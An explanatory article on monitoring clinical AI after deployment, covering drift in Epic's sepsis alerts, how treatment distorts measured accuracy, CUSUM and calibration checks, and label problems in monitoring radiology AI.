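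Wong and colleagues did not compare the alerts with diagnoses, so the study doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate. They also did not measure alert fatigue or what happened to patients during the pause. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and that response may not have suited patients with a virus.

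### Why an alert count cannot show accuracy

An example shows how the same surge can mean opposite things. Suppose that 7% of patients develop sepsis, and that the model issues an alert for 80% of them (its sensitivity) and for 10% of the other patients (its false-positive rate). Among 100 patients, it issues 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 correct alerts and 93 × 0.1 = 9.3 false ones, or 14.9 in total. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is 5.6 / 14.9, or 38%.

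Suppose a new virus gives many patients without sepsis a fever and fast breathing, and the false-positive rate doubles to 20%. Per 100 patients, correct alerts stay at 5.6 and false alerts rise to 18.6, for a total of 24.2. The positive predictive value falls to 23%.

Alternatively, the model may work exactly as before while sepsis becomes more common. If 20.3% of patients develop it, the number of alerts is again 24.2 per 100 patients, but the positive predictive value is 67%. Here are the three situations for 1,000 patients:

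| | Before | More false positives | More sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 70 | 70 | 203 |
| Right alerts | 56 | 56 | 162 |
| Wrong alerts | 93 | 186 | 80 |
| All alerts | 149 | 242 | 242 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 23% | 67% |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 14 | 14 | 41 |

If false positives caused the surge, the hospital should consider raising the threshold or pausing the alerts. If sepsis caused it, the hospital needs more nurses to respond to the alerts. A doctor could usually find out which in a morning by checking a random sample of 20 alerts. She should find about five correct alerts if false positives caused the surge, and about 13 if sepsis did.

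### How accurate the model was

A year after the pause, a team that included Wong and Singh published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, based on 38,455 pre-pandemic stays at Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, which measures how well its scores rank patients, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random scores. At a threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. At those rates, in 1,000 stays the model would identify 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and issue false alarms for about 170 other patients.

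Given these results, the pause probably did patients little harm, though nobody measured the effect. The model was also a poor baseline for monitoring drift, because a comparison of its accuracy in 2019 and 2020 might have shown no decline even though its alerts were bad.

Epic had reported a much higher AUC, 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The team did not think Epic's calculations were wrong. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three independent studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's figure, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

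A model can also score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The original version used antibiotic orders as an input. When another team counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

### The model in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with its own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from Epic and compares the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

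*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version at Mass General Brigham. The software stored its scores for 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing them to clinicians.

| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published in 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
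| Four health systems, 2026 | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | New | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | New | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new version is better, but most of its alerts are still wrong. The positive predictive value is lower at Mass General Brigham partly because Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold that catches more cases. At that threshold, 21% of all visits would trigger an alert. In the four health systems, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for a few hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

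A hospital also can't copy another's threshold, because the four systems needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to reach a sensitivity of 60%. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had no usable score because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and did not yet have a blood count.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 11.4% under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, 6.8% under the definition for hospital quality reports and 5.9% under the one for public health surveillance. The alert threshold may also have differed between the three, but the definitions themselves counted different shares of the same visits as sepsis (2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%, respectively). A hospital that changed definitions mid-year could therefore see its measured predictive value fall even if the model and the patients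 stayed the same.

Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC every week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months. Neither 2026 evaluation covers a shock like the spring of 2020, so it is still unknown how the new version would respond to another pandemic.

### How treatment changes the measurement

Suppose the model issues alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of the 200 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The model's actual positive predictive value is 40%. Nurses and doctors respond to the alerts, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 80 cases. The records then show 50 cases among 200 alerts, or 25%. The drop is due to successful treatment, but an analyst might conclude that the model is getting worse.

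If staff grow tired of the alerts and ignore them all, nobody prevents the 30 cases. The measured value then rises to 40%, so a hospital that judged the model by this figure would think it had improved, although patients are worse off.

Measured sensitivity is also too low. If another 20 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the true sensitivity is 80 / 100, or 80%, but the records give 50 / 70, or 71%. If Epic or the hospital then retrained the model on these records, it could learn to give lower scores to the patients who benefit most from an alert.

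Alerts can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient's record must show both worsening organ function and a suspected infection, identified by an order for a culture and treatment with antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with worsening organ function then meets the definition and the alert counts as correct, although the same patient might never have received the label without it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 validation that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live, which is some reassurance, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original version.

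Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for the cases that treatment prevents:

true predictive value = measured predictive value − (effect of the model on the outcome rate / share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the model lowers the rate of sepsis by 30 cases per 1,000 patients, so its effect is −0.03. The share of patients with an alert is 0.2. The correction gives 0.25 + 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.40, the true value.

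Estimating the model's effect is the hard part. Ansari and colleagues multiply the effect of treatment by the share of patients who receive it, both before and after launch, and subtract the first result from the second. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points and the share treated rises from 10% to 20%, the model's effect is −0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03, or a reduction of 3 percentage points. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. However, the method requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works in these patients, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. It also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model makes one every 15 minutes.

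A hospital could avoid the correction by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients and measuring accuracy among them. This gives data unaffected by the alerts, but is hard to justify once staff rely on them. Tracking deaths or sepsis rates instead would not isolate the model's performance, because these also depend on the season, the available treatments and whether anyone responds to the alerts.

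### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Performativity occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, suggest monitoring the model using only patients who received standard care, without any extra treatment. The model predicts what will happen under standard care, so these patients' outcomes can be compared directly with its predictions.

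Untreated patients are not typical, and their mix of risks changes when doctors trust the model more. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts 100 patients at 10% risk and 100 at 40%. Doctors treat none of the low-risk group and half of the high-risk group. Among the 150 untreated patients, 10 + 20 = 30 develop the condition, or 20%. Later, doctors trust the model more and treat 90% of the high-risk group. Among the 110 patients now untreated, 10 + 4 = 14 develop the condition, or 13%. The rate among untreated patients has fallen by about a third, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

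The rates within each risk group are still 10% and 40%, so Feng and colleagues compare outcomes with predictions among patients with the same predicted risk. This works if at least one of two assumptions holds.

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This is true if doctors decide by the score alone. If they also consider age, for example, the hospital can compare patients of the same age and predicted risk.
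- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that isn't in the record, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same score stays constant. Suppose the true risk at a certain score is 30%, but only 20% among untreated patients because doctors treat those who look worst. If the gap always stays at ten points, a rise from 20% to 30% among the untreated means that the true risk has risen from 30% to 40%.

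Both assumptions can fail in a busy hospital. The first fails when a nurse notices signs that aren't recorded, such as a patient looking grey and confused. During a surge she has less time to look, so the gap may shrink, and the second assumption would then fail too. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who changed how much they relied on unrecorded signs. In the worst case, when this change coincided with the model's decline, the probability of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

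### How the CUSUM chart works

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences between outcomes and expectations until the total is too large to attribute to chance. An ordinary control chart uses mainly the latest week's result, so a CUSUM is better at detecting a small, lasting change.

In its simplest form, each patient contributes the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none) minus the expected risk. Here are five untreated patients:

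| Patient | Expected risk | Outcome | Difference | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 1.9 |

Nobody knows when a decline might have started, so the software tries every possible starting patient. After patient 5, the sum is 1.8 starting from patient 1, 1.9 from patient 2, 1.2 from patient 3, 1.4 from patient 4 and 0.8 from patient 5. The chart shows the largest sum regardless of sign, here 1.9, so it also detects predicted risks that are too high.

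1. The hospital chooses how many patients to monitor and what total probability of a false alarm it will accept, for instance 10% over 400 patients.
2. It collects an initial group of untreated patients, during whose care it assumes the model has not declined. From these it estimates how outcomes normally relate to the scores.
3. For each new untreated patient, the software calculates the expected risk, using only data from earlier patients. It subtracts this from the outcome. The version in the paper also weights the differences by the predicted risk, so that it can detect a decline that affects only high-risk patients.
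4. It adds up the differences from every possible starting point and puts the largest total on the chart.
5. To set the limit, it simulates thousands of series of outcomes for the same patients, assuming that nothing has changed, and makes a chart for each. If the hospital checks after every ten patients, it makes 40 checks, and each can use up 0.25 points of the 10% allowance. With 10,000 simulated series, the software sets the limit at each check so that 25 of them cross it for the first time.
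6. If the real chart crosses the limit, the software gives a warning. Staff look for the cause, correct or retrain the model, and start again from step 2.

The simulations use the actual patients, so the limit adjusts when doctors start treating a different group. Step 2 also means the chart detects changes in calibration, not a model that was badly calibrated from the start. The method counts each patient once, so a hospital with a sepsis model would have to choose one score per patient, such as the last one before a fixed time.

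In simulations, the chart usually detected a decline sooner than the alternatives. It was slower when doctors trusted the model strongly and the decline affected mainly high-risk patients. If doctors treat 95 of every 100 such patients, the chart can use only the other five. Ansari and colleagues object that the method is therefore weakest where treatment distorts the records most. They add that it detects a change but does not measure its size.

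Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia, using records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019 and the chart gave a warning in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health, so the cause was unclear. The chart had a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so one warning is fairly weak evidence.

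With regular retraining, the chart gave no warning and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still close to guessing. A model can be well calibrated and nearly useless, for instance if it gives every patient the average risk. The long wait also suggests that a chart like this suits slow changes better than a surge, since Michigan's nurses needed help within a month.

### Calibration over time

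A much simpler way to monitor calibration is to divide the number of outcomes each month by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means that the two totals matched. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) reports this ratio for a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. From 2018 the ratio varied without a clear trend for two and a half years. In the final year it may have begun to fall, which could mean that the model now overestimates the risk or that the hospital has become better at preventing returns. The ratio can't distinguish these explanations because either one would lower it. Preventing sepsis lowers the measured predictive value of a sepsis model in the same way.

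The ratio can also be 1 when the model's errors cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 5% for each of 800 patients and 40% for each of another 200, which gives 40 + 80 = 120 predicted cases. If 80 of the low-risk patients and 40 of the high-risk patients become ill, the total is also 120 and the ratio is exactly 1, although the model predicted half the actual cases in the low-risk group and twice the actual cases in the high-risk group. A hospital should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each range of risk. Calculating the AUC every week, as Dutta and colleagues did, doesn't replace this, because the AUC only measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

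Vanderbilt also monitors a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. The staff track how many flagged patients they must screen to find one who is at risk, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. The monthly figure was typically 19 until February 2021, when it jumped to 136 after the hospital started using the model for a much broader group of patients. For the original group, the figure was 22, almost the same as before. Without this separate figure, the staff could easily have concluded that the model had failed.

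Software can update the comparison whenever a new outcome arrives instead of waiting for the end of the month. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes this method, called prequential testing, which checks the model's prediction for each patient against that patient's later outcome. This saves some time but doesn't shorten the label delay, and treatment affects the outcomes just as much.

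*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that average performance is not always the best thing to monitor. The data a hospital needs depend on what it monitors. The hospital can estimate some quantities from ordinary records under assumptions like those of Feng and colleagues, but others require an experiment, such as withholding some predictions.

### A dashboard that follows staff actions

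Outcomes may take so long to appear that a hospital has to monitor what staff do in the meantime. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* describes a fall-prevention system that a hospital group in the US Midwest introduced in 2021. When an older patient is about to leave the emergency department, a model estimates the risk that the patient will return within six months because of a fall. If the risk is above a threshold, an alert suggests a referral to a specialist clinic, which the doctor can accept or reject with one click.

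The dashboard counts patients at five stages: eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled for an appointment and seen by the clinic. Control charts track measures of individual steps, such as the weekly referral rate, and a flow diagram shows how many patients continued or dropped out, and why. If the clinic sees fewer patients than expected, staff can tell whether the model flagged fewer people, doctors rejected more alerts or patients never got an appointment.

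This revealed problems that no measure of the model's accuracy would have shown. Doctors were referring patients who were in end-of-life care or already attending the clinic, so the team excluded both groups from the alerts. More patients than expected said they weren't interested, so the team rewrote the explanation in patients' discharge papers. It was too early to tell whether the new explanation had helped. The dashboard does not include the model's accuracy, because the outcome isn't known for six months.

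The clinic had room for an average of five referrals a week, and managers adjusted the alert threshold to match. A similar rule could have kept sepsis alerts at a manageable level in 2020, but it could also have hidden a real increase in illness. In the earlier example with more sepsis, a hospital that limited its alerts to the usual 149 per 1,000 patients could not have alerted staff to all 162 patients the model correctly identified. A hospital that raises its threshold should therefore keep counting the patients who score above the old threshold and have a doctor check a sample of those who no longer trigger an alert.

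## Radiology AI when the true diagnosis is not yet known

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but it can take years to learn whether a patient had the disease a scan was meant to detect, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. This matters because radiology devices made up about 76% of the medical AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that most systems in use lack robust monitoring.

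### From scan to flag

A digital scan is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point. An imaging model is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled scans which patterns go with a disease. It gives each new scan a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the software flags the scan if the score reaches a threshold. In an emergency department, a flag may move a head scan with a possible bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. In breast screening, a flag is a recommendation to recall the woman for further tests. The radiologist then looks at the images and decides.

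If the radiologist recalls a woman after a screening mammogram, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. If she isn't recalled, a missed cancer may stay hidden until it causes symptoms or until her next screening, which in the UK is normally three years later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an interval cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography software, used 39 months of follow-up to count these cancers. For a head scan, there may be no later test, so the only label is the radiologist's report.

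### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 screenings from north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. They used stored images, so the test did not affect anyone's care. At the supplier's threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold.

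The supplier then calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for this site. With that threshold, a graph of Mia's monthly recall rates showed a sudden jump for each of four mammography machines, on different dates. The researchers checked the technical details stored with each image (the headers) and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout. The different dates helped to identify the cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time.

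The solution was to use a threshold of 0.2712 for images from the old version and 0.4319 for images from the new one. The table gives the results for 45,444 screenings that the supplier had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

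The 303 cancers are those that routine screening found. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the human readers had missed.

The supplier needed confirmed diagnoses to correct the jump, although noticing it had required none. It received data on 200 confirmed cancers, but too few were from after the upgrade, so it then received data on another 35 from an upgraded machine. Google's software had a similar problem during a trial run at 12 sites, in which it had no influence on care. The images or patients differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration.

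### Comparing new images with old ones

One way to detect such a change is to test whether this month's images differ from earlier ones. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024).

1. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers.
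2. The software calculates how similar these numbers are for pairs of images within the old set, within the new set and between the two sets.
3. It combines the averages into a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = similarity within old set + similarity within new set − 2 × similarity between sets

4. It mixes all the images, divides them at random into two sets and calculates the MMD again, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

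Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the old set, 0.62 within the new set and 0.55 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If 20 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least that high, the p-value is 2%, and the monitor gives a warning because this is below the usual 5% limit.

Kore and colleagues combined this test with one on the outputs of a model that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared samples of 500 images from periods about a month apart. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 in spring 2020 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The model's AUC barely changed, but this is only limited reassurance. A program had extracted the labels for the 14 findings from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUC did not measure whether the model's outputs were appropriate for a disease it had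 not been trained to identify.

The method's sensitivity depended heavily on which patient group grew. In simulations with 4,000 images in each set, the combined test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised their share from 6% to about 11%. It detected extra patients over 65 only when the addition reached 30%, which raised their share from 62% to about 73%. But the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the largest patient class, than extra outpatients, so rarer groups are not always easier to detect. Kore and colleagues could not explain the differences.

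Small hospitals would wait a long time for a result. When the researchers added images of men, the test detected a 40% addition with 4,000 images. An addition of that size would raise the share of men from, say, 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the test did not detect even a 50% addition. A large department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, but a small one may need months.

Comparing compressed images works only if the changes that matter are visible in them. It can fail if the autoencoder discards a small detail that the diagnosis depends on. It also cannot detect concept drift, such as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. Many of its warnings will be about harmless changes, because a new scanner can make every image look different without affecting the model's accuracy.

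A warning can be useful even when the model itself is no worse, because it may mean that the hospital's quality checks are out of date. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues describe a similar case and recommend using drift warnings to update the sample of patients checked.

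Another way to compare images is to train a second model to tell old ones from new ones, as described in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025). If its AUC is well above 0.5, the images have changed. For an eye-disease system, this worked better than the usual statistical tests but required more data. A hospital should also monitor the image headers, which is much simpler. In Scotland, the version number in the header would have revealed the upgrade with the first image. Yet of the methods that Andersen and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only one, designed for X-rays, used this kind of information.

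### Monitoring the model's outputs

A hospital can also monitor the scores or flags that the model produces, as banks do for credit scores with the population stability index. The Scottish recall rates are an example of such output, and a control chart of each machine's rate would have given a warning within a month. The upgraded machines' lowest monthly rate was 79 recalls from 332 screenings, or 23.8%. If the usual rate is 11%, the chart's upper limit for 332 screenings is 11% + 3 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 332), or 16.2%.

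In the Canadian study, Kore and colleagues applied the MMD test to the model's 14 predicted probabilities for each X-ray. This was nearly as sensitive as testing the images and outputs together, and it requires fewer resources because the hospital does not need an autoencoder.

The method relies on the mix of the model's outputs changing when the model gets worse. But the mix can stay the same if errors offset each other. Suppose 60 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the model flags 54 of them along with 47 scans without a bleed, for a total of 101. After the scanner settings change, it flags 42 scans with a bleed and 59 without. The total is still 101, but missed bleeds have tripled from 6 to 18. As with sepsis alerts, a rise in flags may also mean only that the disease has become more common.

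Image and output monitors can give conflicting results, a problem examined in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026). If the images have changed but the outputs have not, the change may be irrelevant to the diagnosis, or the model may be failing to detect a new disease. If the outputs have changed but the image monitor shows no change, it may have missed a small but important detail. In either case, a radiologist needs to look at some of the scans to find out.

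### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Neither of these methods gives an error rate, but a hospital can estimate one from the model's confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. If its confidence is 95% on 80 scans and 60% on another 20, it should be right on about 76 + 12 = 88 of the 100.

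Neural networks are often too confident, so their probabilities need correction first. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities:

confidence = σ(*d* / *T*)

Here *d* is the difference between the raw scores for the two possible answers, and σ is the logistic function. If *d* is 3, the confidence is 95% with *T* = 1 and 82% with *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that makes average confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled scans. The hospital uses the same *T* for new, unlabelled scans.

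Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare diseases. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a model that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore correct the model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, since models tend to assign too much confidence to common answers and too little to rare ones. They also estimate other measures, such as sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 50 scans with an average corrected probability of disease of 80%, and leaves 1,000 unflagged with an average of 1%. It has probably found 40 cases and missed 10, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%.

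Li and colleagues tested their tool, MOVAL, on six tasks with medical and everyday images, in 6,572 test settings. In real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those of the best earlier methods. In tasks that involve outlining a structure, such as a brain lesion, they had over 50% less error.

All this assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way after the change as before. Zhang (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, tested chest X-ray models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on and found that this assumption clearly failed. The models' AUC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Temperature scaling with the original data hardly improved calibration, and it made the models more confident about their wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease. Zhang did not test MOVAL, whose separate corrections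 might have done better, but those corrections also come from old data. If a new scanner makes a model confidently wrong, the hospital will get a reassuring estimate even though the model has become less reliable.

### Disagreement with a panel of models

A hospital can compare a model's answer with those of other models instead of relying on the model's own confidence. Fang and colleagues built a panel of five models with different designs, all trained to detect bleeding in the brain. Each analyzes the same head scan as the commercial product, and the software reports the percentage that agree with the product's answer. Low agreement is a warning to look more closely or get a second opinion. The method doesn't need access to the commercial product's internal workings, which suppliers rarely allow.

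In a test on nearly 3,000 head scans, warnings improved overall accuracy when the product reported a bleed, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common they were. Here is an invented example for 1,000 scans that the product calls clear, assuming that the panel questions 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Bleeds rare | Bleeds common |
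|---|---|---|
| Bleeds missed by the product | 10 | 50 |
| Useful warnings | 6 | 30 |
| False warnings | 99 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are useful | 6% | 24% |

If bleeds are rare, a radiologist who takes every warning seriously spends a lot of time on false alarms and may start to see bleeds that aren't there. In the test, false alarms often outweighed the benefit in this situation. A hospital could therefore show warnings only when the product reports a bleed, or require stronger disagreement before showing one when it doesn't.

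The panel has to make different mistakes from the product. If all six models miss the same faint bleed, agreement is 100% and the radiologist is falsely reassured. Fang and colleagues found that the panel failed mostly on scans that are also difficult for radiologists, such as those with very subtle bleeds. Its performance also differed by sex, age and race. Adding models improved the panel, with four or five working best, and adding training scans improved it up to about a quarter of the full set. A hospital doesn't need labels for the scans it monitors, but it still needs labelled scans to train a panel for each disease.

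A hospital could track average agreement between the product and the panel each week to detect drift. A fall would mean the two had begun to respond differently to the scans, but the hospital could not tell from it which had become worse. The test used a single collection of scans, so it is unclear how quickly weekly tracking would reveal a real decline.

### Radiologists' reports as labels

For many scans, the best available label is the radiologist's report, which usually arrives within hours or days. Reports are free text, and reading thousands of them by hand is too expensive, but hospitals can now use language models to extract the diagnoses.

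In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Flanders, Peng and colleagues used this method to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the product processed 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals and flagged 1,469 of them. Nine language models read the conclusion of each scan's report and answered whether it described a fresh bleed. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mainly those that conflicted with the product's result.

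Of the reviewed reports, 236 (14%) were too vague or incomplete to classify; some said only that nothing had changed since the last scan. Among the rest, the best single language model identified 85% of the reports that described a bleed, and 78% of the reports it labelled as bleeds did describe one. Several models mistook scalp bruises for bleeding inside the skull. These figures are lower than they would be for ordinary reports, because disputed cases are harder. Flanders and colleagues contrast them with a check of 200 randomly chosen scans, all flagged by another product, in which no report was ambiguous and a version of GPT-4 missed only one bleed.

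How good the product appeared depended on which language models supplied the labels. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between the product and the labels, was 0.52 when GPT-4o supplied them and 0.57 when all nine models voted (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance). A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to the vote would see an improvement even if the product hadn't changed. The higher figure shows only that the vote's labels agreed more closely with the product, not that they were better.

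Language models can also change when their supplier updates them. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology training exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Hospitals should keep the same version of the labelling model for as long as they can, and recheck the model against human readers when they change versions.

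Even a few wrong labels can distort the results for a rare disease. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies this problem by simulation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the product flags 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. The language model labels all 50 bleeds correctly but also wrongly labels 2% of the other 950 scans, or 19, as bleeds. If the product flags one of those 19, its measured sensitivity is 46 / 69, or 67%. The hospital might replace a good product because of a 2% error rate in labelling the scans without bleeds.

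A different error, called incorporation bias, arises when radiologists see the AI's result before they write the report, as they could in the study by Flanders and colleagues. The AI then influences the label that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the AI detects 48, a true sensitivity of 80%. Radiologists reading without AI would find ten of the 12 bleeds it missed, but those who have seen its negative result look less carefully and find only four.

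| | Reports written without AI | Reports written after seeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI detected | 48 | 48 |
| Other bleeds in the reports | 10 | 4 |
| Measured sensitivity | 83% | 92% |
| Bleeds nobody reported | 2 | 8 |

The AI looks better in the second column, although the AI is the same and four times as many patients have an unreported bleed. When a radiologist accepts a wrong result, the report agrees with the AI and the hospital counts the result as correct. Report-based monitoring therefore misses exactly the errors that reach patients, and it misses more of them as radiologists rely more on the AI. Treatment can also distort the measured accuracy of a sepsis model, but in that case the records at least describe what happened to the patient.

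The best way to check the AI before the true diagnosis is known is to have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing its results, including scans it did not flag. This takes time, but it would also show how often radiologists accept the AI's mistakes. Later scans and biopsies can provide an independent diagnosis for some patients, but mostly those a doctor already suspected of having the disease.

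### Evidence and official requirements

Few hospitals have tried these methods in practice. Andersen and colleagues screened 13,329 publications and found 39 that described a specific way of monitoring clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical work. Accuracy measures were the most common, appearing in 27 publications, although they normally require outcome labels. The review found just one official guideline, which gave little detail and seemed to be written on the assumption that hospitals had the labels they needed. Most of the methods designed for AI appeared in only one publication each, so nobody had confirmed them independently.

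Guan and colleagues conclude that checks based on labels suit periodic audits, while output monitoring is better for continuous use. They also stress finding the cause of a warning before correcting the model. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner has changed the images, the model may need retraining on new images. The Scottish researchers did this well by finding the upgrade before setting a threshold for each version.

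The FDA increasingly expects oversight to continue after a device goes on sale, an approach it calls total product lifecycle management. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measurements to use, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request created no new duties. Fang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still little guidance on real-time monitoring of how reliable a model's predictions are.

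*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating every monitoring task as a formal test of whether data from before and after launch differ, partly because the FDA expects statistically valid evidence. This would give hospitals a known false-alarm rate, but, as with credit scores, whether a test detects a change depends heavily on the sample size.

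The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that collects AI results together with information from radiologists' reports. Departments can compare their figures with those of other sites. This could help them find the cause of a decline, because a supplier's faulty update should affect many hospitals at once, while a scanner upgrade affects only the hospital that installed it. However, the registry also depends on reports, so it can't correct for radiologists who saw the AI's result before writing them.

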